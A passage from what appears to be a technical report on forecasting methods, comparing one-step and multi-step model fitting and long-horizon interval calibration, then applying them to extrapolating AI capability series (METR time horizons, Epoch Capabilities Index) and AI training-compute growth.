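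Results from a much richer state-space model support the same conclusion. *A new approach to multi-step forecasting using dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models* (Kapetanios, Price and Theodoridis, 2015), a Bank of England working paper, fits a standard model of the American economy to seven quarterly series. The model is built from assumptions about how households, firms and the central bank behave. The paper estimates it first by the one-step likelihood, then by the likelihood of whole forecast paths up to two, three and finally eight quarters long. The second method is closely related to the joint path criterion, which should give nearly the same answer as the one-step likelihood when the model is correct.

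The forecasts changed more than this would suggest. When the models were fitted to 174 quarters of data up to 1997 and used to forecast 1998 to 2007, the multi-step fits were more accurate than the one-step fits in most cases, and many of these gains were statistically significant. Results were more mixed when the test period included the financial crisis, though the multi-step fits were still better overall. They also tended to be better when the model was re-estimated every quarter, but fewer of the differences were significant. As in the older smoothing trial, fitting at the same horizon as the forecast did not work best.

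Two details make these results harder to carry over to other models. First, the multi-step fits often forecast better even one quarter ahead, where the one-step fit should have the advantage, so better alignment with the forecast distance cannot be the whole explanation. Second, some estimates were unstable. The parameter that links government spending to productivity was 0.05 in the one-step fit, then 0.53, 0.55, 0.11 and 0.51 as the fitting distance rose from two to five quarters. A likelihood with several peaks could cause such jumps, and because of this concern each search was restarted from 100 different points.

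Kapetanios and colleagues suggest that the longer stretches give a better estimate of the economy's current state. In a simulation with added measurement noise, the eight-step version reduced the error of that estimate by 2.5% when the noise was half as large as the signal and by about 11% when it was twice as large. But a Kalman filter with the correct noise variance already gives the best possible estimate. The gain therefore probably comes from noise that the model left out, which a forecaster could handle by adding a noise term.

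Statisticians have also tested all the criteria on two well-known monthly series. For temperatures at one location in Greenland, they fitted a model to 1,956 months and forecast the next five years. The one-step fit did poorly on every error measure, and the joint path criterion gave almost the same forecasts. The 60-month-ahead fit was the most accurate, but its persistence parameter was near −1, and climatologists expect a positive value. All the fits predicted a slow decline and differed mainly in the level where it started. The trial used only one starting date, so each fit was tested on a single five-year forecast.

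The second series counts airline passengers. Its seasonal swings grow with the total, but the statisticians deliberately used a model with swings of constant size. The fit at a single distance, twelve months, forecast the twelfth month well but the other months badly. The trace, geometric, cumulative and joint criteria all beat both it and the one-step fit. The single-distance criterion had been the best of the multi-step criteria on the Greenland data, so its failure here is a reason to prefer criteria that include the nearer distances.

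### How few separate long-range errors a series holds

Each of these trials used far more data than an AI series provides, and the difference matters more for errors many steps ahead than for those a few steps ahead. Long forecasts from neighbouring dates overlap, so if one misses because growth sped up partway through, the others miss too. As a rule of thumb, a series of $n$ points gives only about $n/h$ separate errors $h$ steps ahead.

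For a random walk, we can calculate the figure more exactly by finding how many independent errors would give as precise an estimate of the typical squared error as the overlapping ones do.

| Quarters ahead | Errors from 20 points | Worth this many separate errors | Errors from 40 points | Worth this many separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 38 | 38 |
| 4 | 15 | 5.8 | 35 | 13.1 |
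| 8 | 11 | 2.5 | 31 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 3 | 1.1 | 23 | 2.6 |

With five years of quarterly data, the three forecast errors at the four-year horizon give barely more information than one independent error would. If one model's typical error were twice another's and we had one independent error from each, the worse model would look better about 30% of the time. With 18 independent errors from each, it would look better less than 1% of the time.

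With a multi-step criterion, the forecaster has to estimate the parameters from only a few separate errors, then judge the result in a rolling-origin test with few more. Even the Bank of England trial, with ten years of forecasts to score, contained only three separate three-year periods. Trials that cover many series or products can average over them, which is how Marcellino and colleagues reached clear conclusions, but a forecaster with one series cannot.

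### How often long-range intervals contain the outcome

Long-range forecasts also need intervals with accurate coverage. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, checked intervals 10, 25 and 50 years ahead on 136 annual series from up to 18 countries, most of them about 150 years long. They started with 48 years of data, made forecasts, then moved forward a year and repeated. The intervals were meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time, rather than the customary 95%, because misses in the far tails are too rare to measure reliably in samples of this size. A series with 93 ten-year forecasts has at most ten that do not overlap, and the same series has at most four at 25 years and two at 50.

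Ninety-two of the series are growth rates or returns, such as growth in output per person, productivity, population and consumer prices. The models forecast the average over the coming years, which for a growth rate is the total gain on a log scale divided by the number of years. The table gives each model's median coverage across these 92 series and its typical interval width relative to the first model's. When applied to the level of a series, the first model is the random walk with drift and the last is the smooth trend without noise.

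| Model of the growth rate | Coverage, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Relative width, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average, independent departures | 50% | 42% | 27% | 1 |
| Constant average, Müller–Watson variance | 64% | 58% | 49% | 1.4 |
| Departures that fade | 70% | 66% | 54% | 1.5 |
| Müller–Watson, persistence unknown | 73% | 67% | 58% | 1.7 |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% | 14 |

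The constant-growth model gave intervals that were too narrow, and the model in which growth follows a random walk gave intervals too wide to be of much use. Letting departures from average growth fade gave nearly the right coverage at 10 and 25 years. Lunsford and West also scored the models by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. On that score, fading departures did as well as constant growth at 10 and 25 years, and the random walk did three to five times worse. For interest rates, real exchange rates and investment shares, however, the model with a constant average covered only 13% of outcomes at ten years, against 70% for a random walk. No single model suited both groups of series.

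The constant-growth model fails when good years tend to follow good years. It computes its forecast interval from the one-step, year-to-year variance, but averages over a decade then vary more than that variance implies. The model did about as well as the others for output, productivity and share returns, where one year's value does little to predict the next.

The economists Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson devised a way to measure the slow variation directly, and thus another way to fit a model for the long run. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, an earlier version of the same study, set it out step by step. The forecaster first regresses the growth rates $x_1, \dots, x_T$ on a few slow cosine waves:

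$$\psi_{j,t} = \sqrt{2}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi j\,(t-\tfrac{1}{2})}{T}\right), \qquad \hat\beta_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\psi_{j,t}\,x_t$$

Wave $j$ completes a cycle in $2T/j$ periods. With 48 years of data and eight waves, the cycles last from 96 years down to 12, and the forecaster throws away everything faster. The eight coefficients then stand in for the whole series. If growth has a constant average and its departures die out reasonably quickly, each coefficient is approximately normal with variance $\omega^2/T$, where $\omega^2$ measures how strongly growth varies in the long run. Averaging the squares of the $q$ coefficients gives an estimate, and the interval for average growth over the next $h$ periods follows:

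$$\hat\omega^2 = \frac{T}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\hat\beta_j^2, \qquad \bar x \pm t_q\sqrt{\hat\omega^2\left(\frac{1}{h}+\frac{1}{T}\right)}$$

The multiplier $t_q$ comes from a Student-t distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom, which allows for the small number of coefficients behind the estimate. Another version assumes that growth is a random walk. A third tries eight values for the persistence, gives each the same prior weight and averages the resulting forecasts.

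The first two rows of the coverage table have the same central forecasts and differ only in their intervals. Measuring the variance from slow waves made the intervals about 40% wider and raised coverage at ten years from 50% to 64%. Proietti's local likelihood also ignores the fast waves, but here the slow waves affect only the width of the interval, not the central forecast.

The invented six-point series has five changes, of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 doublings. The Müller–Watson method fits two waves to these changes, with cycles of ten and five half-years and coefficients of −0.44 and 0.14. They give $\hat\omega^2 = 0.52$, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary variance of the changes. Eight half-years ahead, the central forecast is 18.2 doublings, the same as for the random walk with drift. The ordinary 68% interval runs from 15.7 to 20.7, and the Müller–Watson interval from 13.9 to 22.5. The Müller–Watson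 interval is wider because its variance is larger and because its multiplier is 1.31 with only two coefficients.

The method makes proper use of the little long-run information in a series, but it cannot add any. Lunsford and West found no well-calibrated model for 50-year forecasts, the first of which used 48 years of data. A four-year forecast from five years of data is proportionally closer to that case than to the ten-year forecasts, for which several of the models worked.

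## Extrapolating AI capability series

Most people who extrapolate AI capability series choose a curve, fit it by least squares to the logarithm of METR's time horizon or to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and extend it, without estimating any variances. Their choice of curve fixes in advance how the growth rate may change, which the slope variance governs in a state-space trend model.

### Curves and the trend models behind them

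The most common curve fitted to AI capability series is a straight line, which is the trend model with zero level and slope variances. Kwa and colleagues fitted one to the log time horizon and got an in-sample R² of 0.98.

A piecewise line changes slope at one or more dates. In a state-space model, each change is one large slope disturbance, with no others until the next break. Discarding old data can be represented the same way. If the line also jumps at a break, the model has a level disturbance on the same date.

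*Superexponential* curves bend upwards even on a log scale, which means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the quadratic version, the growth rate rises by the same amount every period. The local linear trend model has no such case, because its slope is as likely to fall as to rise. To get one, the forecaster would have to add a constant $c$ to the slope equation:

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + c + \zeta_t$$

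The choice of trend changes the forecast a great deal. A quadratic fitted to the six-point series (0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7) has a ninth of the squared error of a straight line. It forecasts almost 35 doublings eight periods ahead, compared with 17.4 for the line and 23 for the smooth trend without noise.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling $\gamma$. If the time horizon follows $h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)$, then $\log h$ grows at rate $\delta_1(1 - h/\gamma)$. Far below the ceiling, this rate is nearly constant, so the curve looks like a straight line on a log scale. Near the ceiling, the rate shrinks by a constant factor each period, as in a damped trend with $\phi = e^{-\delta_1}$.

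| Curve on the log scale | Growth rate | Nearest state-space trend model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant | Straight line plus noise |
| Line with a break | Constant, changes once | The same, with one slope disturbance at a chosen date |
| Quadratic | Rises by a fixed amount each period | Trend model with a constant drift in the slope |
| Exponential | Rises by a fixed percentage each period | Damped trend equations with $\phi$ above 1 |
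| Hyperbolic | Infinite at a finite date | None with fixed parameters |
| Sigmoid | Constant, then fades to zero | Straight line at first, damped trend later |

The main evidence on which of these curves to use comes from four comparisons published in 2026. None of them fits a local linear trend model or exponential smoothing, and none sets a curve's parameters by its errors several steps ahead, so they cannot show whether one-step or multi-step fitting suits AI series better. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) come closest to a state-space model in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* One variant of their model uses a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces, with coefficients that follow a random walk. Each coefficient equals the previous one plus a random step, and the typical step size, which they estimate, corresponds to the level variance.

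### Epoch AI's test on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the comparison most like a rolling-origin test. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four metrics: the Epoch index, METR's log time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that requires AI models to submit working code. The curves were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with an optional break, and five that bend upwards.

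Epoch AI started with a cutoff of January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the Epoch index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, then moved each cutoff forward one observation at a time. It scored forecasts by their error on the next point and, separately, by their errors on all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of the cutoff. It chose the six-month error in advance as the main score.

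The six-month score includes releases from a week after the cutoff as well as from near the end of the window, so it is closer to the trace criterion than to the squared error at a single distance. Epoch AI used these errors only to rank the curves, and fitted each curve's parameters by ordinary least squares on the earlier data.

The pair of separate lines gave the best forecasts on three of the four metrics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each metric, and Epoch AI concludes that the data cannot determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line was best. Epoch AI suggests that the acceleration did not appear on this benchmark because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not targeted in recent training.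 WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

The winning curve benefits from hindsight. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, so at the earliest cutoffs for the time horizon and the Epoch index there were no data for fitting the curve's second line, and no forecaster then would have thought to include it. A local linear trend model with a positive slope variance doesn't require anyone to anticipate the change in slope, although it would have taken several releases to adjust.

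The three metrics that agree are not independent either. The Epoch index includes mathematics benchmarks, and all three lean towards programming and mathematics, which developers can easily train models on because a computer can check the answers.

Six months is also a short time for distinguishing growth rates. After six months, a doubling every four months and a doubling every seven months give values that differ by a factor of 1.6, which is less than METR's usual measurement error. Repeating the test only partly makes up for this, because there are fewer than five separate six-month periods between January 2024 and the report's publication in April 2026, and fewer than three in the WeirdML test.

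Epoch AI tested how fragile the rankings were by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series for daily data. Any curve that ranked above the original leader in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. This is a good check against one odd observation, but a much weaker one against a single event that affects many observations, such as the arrival of reasoning models.

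### Four shapes with the same past

METR estimates each AI model's time horizon and then fits a line through the estimates. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the time horizons and the trend together from the results on individual tasks, and let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off.

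All four fits matched the past data about equally well. Their calibration was nearly identical, and their scores on a leave-one-out test differed by at most about six points, which Moss treats as too small to tell them apart. They differ much more in when they reach long time horizons. The table gives the average date from each fit, with the 95% credible interval in brackets.

| Shape | One-month time horizon | 125-year time horizon |
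|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic trends reach the one-month threshold 10 months apart and the 125-year threshold 31 months apart. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

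A leave-one-out score tests how well a curve predicts each result from the others, including results from AI models released later, so it does not measure how well the curve forecasts at short or long range. It is probably also a weak test of the trend's shape, because an AI model's results on other tasks already reveal most of its ability.

Moss treats the human times as exactly known and warns that this makes all the intervals too narrow. The analysis also covers only the AI models that METR measured for its January 2026 update. When older models were included, the four shapes still scored within about three points of one another, but a kink appeared around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve followed well. A piecewise line might have done better, but Moss did not fit one because the programs took too long to run.

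Moss found a bigger disagreement about the level when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. A task of average difficulty for its length is easier to get right 80% of the time than a random task of the same length, because the random task may be unusually hard. Under the straight line, using a random task instead of an average one moves the date of a one-month time horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. Under the quadratic, the delay is 11 months. The size of this effect is disputed. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were far shorter. But this is an error in the level, so it matters less than the shape of the trend in long-range forecasts. For a 125-year time horizon at 80% success on a random task, the straight line and the quadratic give dates 44 months apart.

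### The case for a ceiling

Ge and colleagues argue that the data support a slowdown at least as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 AI models that had set METR records up to November 2025. Its inflection point, after which growth slows in absolute terms, fell on 6 June 2025, already in the past. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but found an inflection point far in the future.

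Much of the difference comes from the scale on which each fit measured errors. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives every AI model's percentage error the same weight. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizon itself. A 10% error on a three-hour time horizon adds 324 square minutes to their total squared error, while overestimating a four-minute one by a factor of two adds 16. Their sigmoid therefore follows the last few releases closely and is little affected by data from earlier years.

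They also propose a richer model with two technologies, the base language model and reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid, and their effects multiply:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big)$$

Here $b(t)$ is the base ability of AI models released at time $t$, $r(t)$ is the quality of their reasoning (zero for AI models without it), and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ scale the two contributions. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast follows METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

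To compare the fits, Ge and colleagues used the mean squared error on the same data that set the parameters.

| Curve | Mean squared error in sample |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two technologies, each a sigmoid | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two technologies, each a flexible curve | 512 |
| Two technologies, each an exponential | 2,875 |

This score involves no forecasts. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the curves minimise different errors and some have more parameters. They present their work as a warning that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of their own.

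Later measurements contradicted both curves. The single sigmoid had its inflection point in 2025, when frontier time horizons were between one and four hours. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this one had a ceiling of a few hours. In the month the preprint appeared, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours. The two-technology curve levels off by the autumn of 2026, but in METR's November figures the time horizon was still doubling every few months.

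The two-technology idea may still be useful because it suggests why growth might come in bursts. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. On the log scale, growth slows by one step each time a technology passes its inflection point, and it stops after the last. In the theorem, all the technologies exist from the start. If new ones keep arriving, each adds a burst of growth that fades, much like a slope disturbance in a damped trend. Long-run growth then depends on the value the slope decays to. A slope that decays to zero produces a plateau and implies that nothing replaces reasoning, while one that decays to a positive rate implies that new techniques will turn up about as often as before. Ge and colleagues say that data cannot determine which is right.

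### Held-out tasks instead of held-out dates

Nguyen and Fithian's statistical critique of October 2026 does use unseen data, but it holds out tasks. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted their statistical models to four, and predicted success on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting tasks. Both of their new methods beat METR's approach on all 12 scores. Most of the gain came from AI models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

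Because the fit doesn't use release dates, this test shows how well a method measures existing AI models but not how well it predicts the next one. The critique still matters to forecasters, who have to decide which series to extend. Nguyen and Fithian's method also estimates an ability score for each AI model, and after rescaling, these scores match METR's log time horizons with an R² of 0.996. Their corrected time horizons match METR's less closely, so METR's chart may be a better record of AI ability than of the human time shown on its axis.

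A forecast of a one-month time horizon therefore extrapolates both the trend in ability and, for tasks longer than any in the suite, the relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why that relation should stay as regular as it has been so far. If it has another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, a state-space model would again incorrectly fit it as faster growth.

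### Looking back from March 2025

Estimates of the doubling time depend on when people made them and on how much history they used.

| Estimate | Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only | about 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | AI models since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | AI models since 2024 | 89 days |
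| Moss, February 2026 | January 2026 task suite | 4.3 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Recent AI models | about 3.6 months |

The August 2025 figure comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), and the latest from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update for the last quarter of 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that followed the January update, had already reported that pace, up from about threefold annual growth before 2024. Over four years, threefold annual growth multiplies the time horizon by 81 and tenfold growth by 10,000.

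In March 2025, the best time horizon was about 50 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A forecaster looking 20 months ahead would have predicted 6 hours from the long-run slope of one doubling every seven months, or 27 hours from the recent slope of one doubling every four months. Kinniment and colleagues report that public AI models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The forecast from the recent slope was within an hour of that figure, while the forecast from the long-run slope was too low by a factor of more than four.

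This was far from obvious in March 2025. The faster rate rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. If six releases spread evenly over a year each have an independent error of half a doubling, the standard error of the slope is 0.05 doublings a month. After 20 months, that alone makes the forecast uncertain by one doubling either way, even if the growth rate does not change. A responsive trend model, the kind that one-step fitting often produces, would have followed the six points and come close to the 27 hours, while a stiff one would have stayed nearer to 6 hours.

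The period just before, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1 almost 21 months later, shows the opposite result.

| | March 2023 to December 2024 | March 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 4 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Forecast, doubling every 7 months | 31 minutes | 6 hours |
| Forecast, doubling every 4 months | 2.4 hours | 27 hours |
| METR's later estimate | 39 minutes | up to 27 hours |

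The comparison slightly favors the seven-month rate, because Kwa and colleagues estimated it partly from these AI models. But a 2023 forecast of four-month doublings would have been almost four times too high. Forecasts of fast growth could also be too high as late as the summer of 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very rapid progress that year, possibly reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

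### Why this one result cannot decide between the slopes

A 20-month forecast gives only one error, so even if the long-run slope were usually the better guide, it would do worse in some comparisons like these by chance. Both episodes in the table also depend on the dates chosen for them.

The task suite also changed twice between the forecast and the outcome. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 AI models for the January 2026 suite and described the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The November tasks are newer than the January suite. Nobody can tell from the two end points how much of the rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours comes from better AI models and how much from different tasks.

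The figures are also not quite consistent. If the time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months for the whole period, it would have reached 39 hours, not 27. Growth may have been slower early on, or the new tasks may give lower readings than the old ones would have. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is a stronger hint that the new tasks give lower readings. METR's old suite gave it about 12 hours in February 2026, and nine months of 3.6-month doublings would take that to about 68 hours, two and a half times the new figure of 27 hours. But the 12-hour estimate was very noisy, so it may have been too high.

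How accurate a forecast looks can depend heavily on the task suite used to measure it. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March 2026 this median already looked too low, partly because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. On the new tasks, however, METR's figure for November was 27 hours, close to Cotra's median.

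ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the 27-hour figure were too high by that factor, the true value would be just under 12 hours and the implied doubling time 5.2 months. If it were too low by the same factor, the doubling time would be 3.2 months. The figure would have to be 4.5 times too high to bring the doubling time back to seven months. Growth was therefore probably faster than the long-run trend. The exact doubling time is much less certain, and a single episode cannot show how often recent changes in slope last.

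The series also cannot show how long the current faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown so far. A forecaster who expects one needs a slope that decays towards the older rate, but the series does not yet contain enough information to estimate how fast it should decay.

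### The Epoch index since GPT-5

The Epoch index, which uses a different mix of benchmarks, provides another check on the recent slope. On its scale, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier.

| Forecast from GPT-5, 15 months ahead | Points |
|---|---|
| Older rate for AI models without reasoning, 6 a year | 157.5 |
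| Rate since September 2024, 14 a year | 167.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The recent slope beat the older one here too, but it was still too low by about 6 points, or five and a half months of progress at that slope. The gain since GPT-5 averages 19 points a year. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the rate when Epoch launched the index, that would be a doubling about every three months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months.

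The check has weaknesses too. GPT-5 may have been below the trend when it came out, so a line drawn from it may start too low. Ending the comparison at a new record can also make growth look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that Epoch may revisit the two points that set the scale. Even without these problems, one reading 6 points above a line would be too little to establish a faster slope.

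METR seems not to see a change of slope in the index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR published a note on 5 December 2026 about a conflict between series. OpenAI's data on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, break from their earlier trend, while the Epoch index and a METR measure called MCI do not. METR suggests, only as a possible explanation, that AI models differ in how well they use several output tokens, the small units of text they produce one after another. Whether a forecaster finds a break in growth can therefore depend on the series.

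### A jump or a steeper slope

METR examined AECI, an internal capability index at Anthropic, to assess how far AI is speeding up the company's research. It estimated that progress on the index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR's broader estimate, for the growth of capabilities overall, is a factor of about 2, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The baseline is the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

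LessWrong user dprkay (2026) suggests a different trend for the chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, in which the index jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of AI models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay accepts METR's argument that a jump alone does not explain the data, but finds that a jump with a moderate increase in slope fits quite well.

In a local linear trend model, the dispute is over how much of a surprise to assign to the level disturbance and how much to the slope disturbance. METR's chart shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the change. With the same starting slope, dprkay's version gives about 25 points a year. Both forecasts pass through today's data, and they differ by one point next quarter and by 16 points after four years. The one-point difference would be hard to see, because dprkay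 notes gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what seem to be early and later versions of the same AI model.

Outsiders cannot settle this by refitting the series. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

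## Extrapolating AI compute series

Companies announce part of their spending on chips and data centres years in advance. These announcements can help forecasters judge when compute growth will slow, which is hard to predict from past measurements if growth has been steady.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Over four years, that interval runs from 256-fold to almost 1,300-fold growth. The other estimates in the table are Epoch AI's for AI models in general, single data centres and chip sales, and one for OpenAI based on figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

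| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |
| Training compute, AI models in general | 4.4× | 5.6 months | Since 2010 |
| All computing capacity used by OpenAI | 4.1× | 5.9 months | End of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Largest single AI data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Since 2024 |

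Estimates of growth in training compute have hardly changed from the 2024 figure of 4× to 5× a year for frontier models. The chip estimate has changed more. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022. The newer figure measures quarterly sales instead of the accumulated total and excludes the surge of 2023, when sales grew about 6×. The two estimates are therefore not strictly comparable, but extending them for four years gives 119-fold growth from the earlier one and 39-fold from the newer one.

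Epoch AI also finds some evidence that chip sales have slowed further since 2024. The evidence is not statistically significant, and the slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A one-step fit tends to react too strongly to lulls like this, where the departure from trend fades.

Converting fiscal quarters to calendar quarters also distorts the chip series. Nvidia's fiscal quarters start about a month into the calendar quarter, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them by assuming a constant rate of sales within each one. Each calendar figure therefore combines a third of one fiscal quarter's sales with two thirds of the next quarter's. Even if growth in successive fiscal quarters were independent, neighbouring growth rates in the converted series would have a correlation of about 0.4. A one-step fit would tend to wrongly attribute this correlation to a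 drifting growth rate, but the conversion barely affects errors two years ahead.

For training compute, the bigger problem is missing data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found no compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed AI systems, including all those released in 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. The Kalman filter can skip missing observations, but the uncertainty in its estimates of the current level and slope grows with every gap.

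### When a new model uses less compute

GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue that pattern.

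Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to advances in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. The new techniques could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the initial training compute. OpenAI was short of time, so it applied them to a smaller model. Epoch expected training compute to return to its trend once post-training made up a large share of the total, though the return might not last long.

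The true ratio of GPT-5's compute to GPT-4.5's is unknown, but suppose GPT-5 used half as much. Growth of 5× a year would have implied 2.2 times as much, so the one-step error is −2.2 doublings. In a local linear trend model, this shortfall could be noise, a level shift or a lower growth rate.

| Treatment of the shortfall | Forecast four years after GPT-5, relative to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| All noise | 1,400× |
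| All level shift | 310× |
| All lower growth rate | 1/500× |
| Mixed, with level weight 0.5 and slope weight 0.05 | 360× |

The third row is absurd because it projects one decline forward for four years, and no sensible variances would produce it. Epoch's explanation fits none of the pure cases because it describes a departure that lasts for several releases and then fades. One-step fitting would tend to favour the level shift, because the next few releases are likely to be low too. Fitting to forecasts several years ahead would favour noise if the series contained earlier departures that had faded. A short series has no errors from such long forecasts to fit to, including any that start from GPT-5.

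Measurement error may matter more than the fitting rule here. If both compute estimates have a standard deviation of about two doublings, as in the middle of Epoch's three confidence bands, an error of 2.2 doublings is not unusual, and most of it should count as noise under either fit.

The drop may also be missing from the series. Epoch AI's frontier trend follows the five largest training runs at any time, so a smaller flagship model can fall outside it. At 5× a year, compute would have grown 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. But Epoch AI notes that most of the best-performing models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which is growth of at most 1.6× a year. A forecaster interested in capability needs to decide whether to extend the series of largest runs or the series of best-performing models before choosing how to fit it.

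### Limits that have not yet shown up

Neither one-step nor multi-step errors can reveal a limit that has not yet slowed growth, because it has not affected the data. One example is the length of training runs. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, frontier models will reach that limit around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). Without the 1.4× growth in run length, compute growth would fall from 5× to 3.6× a year. Epoch also estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of all scaling since 2018, and removing that third would leave growth of 2.9× a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

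Growth in frontier developers' compute may also slow once they use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world total. Maintaining 4× growth would then require AI capital spending, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

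Extrapolating power use gives a similar result. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI equates the last figure to the power use of 1.5 million American homes. If power use tripled every year for four more years, it would reach 154 gigawatts, equivalent to more than 120 million homes. The three data points lie almost exactly on a straight line on a log scale, and a fitted trend would extend that line without indicating any problem.

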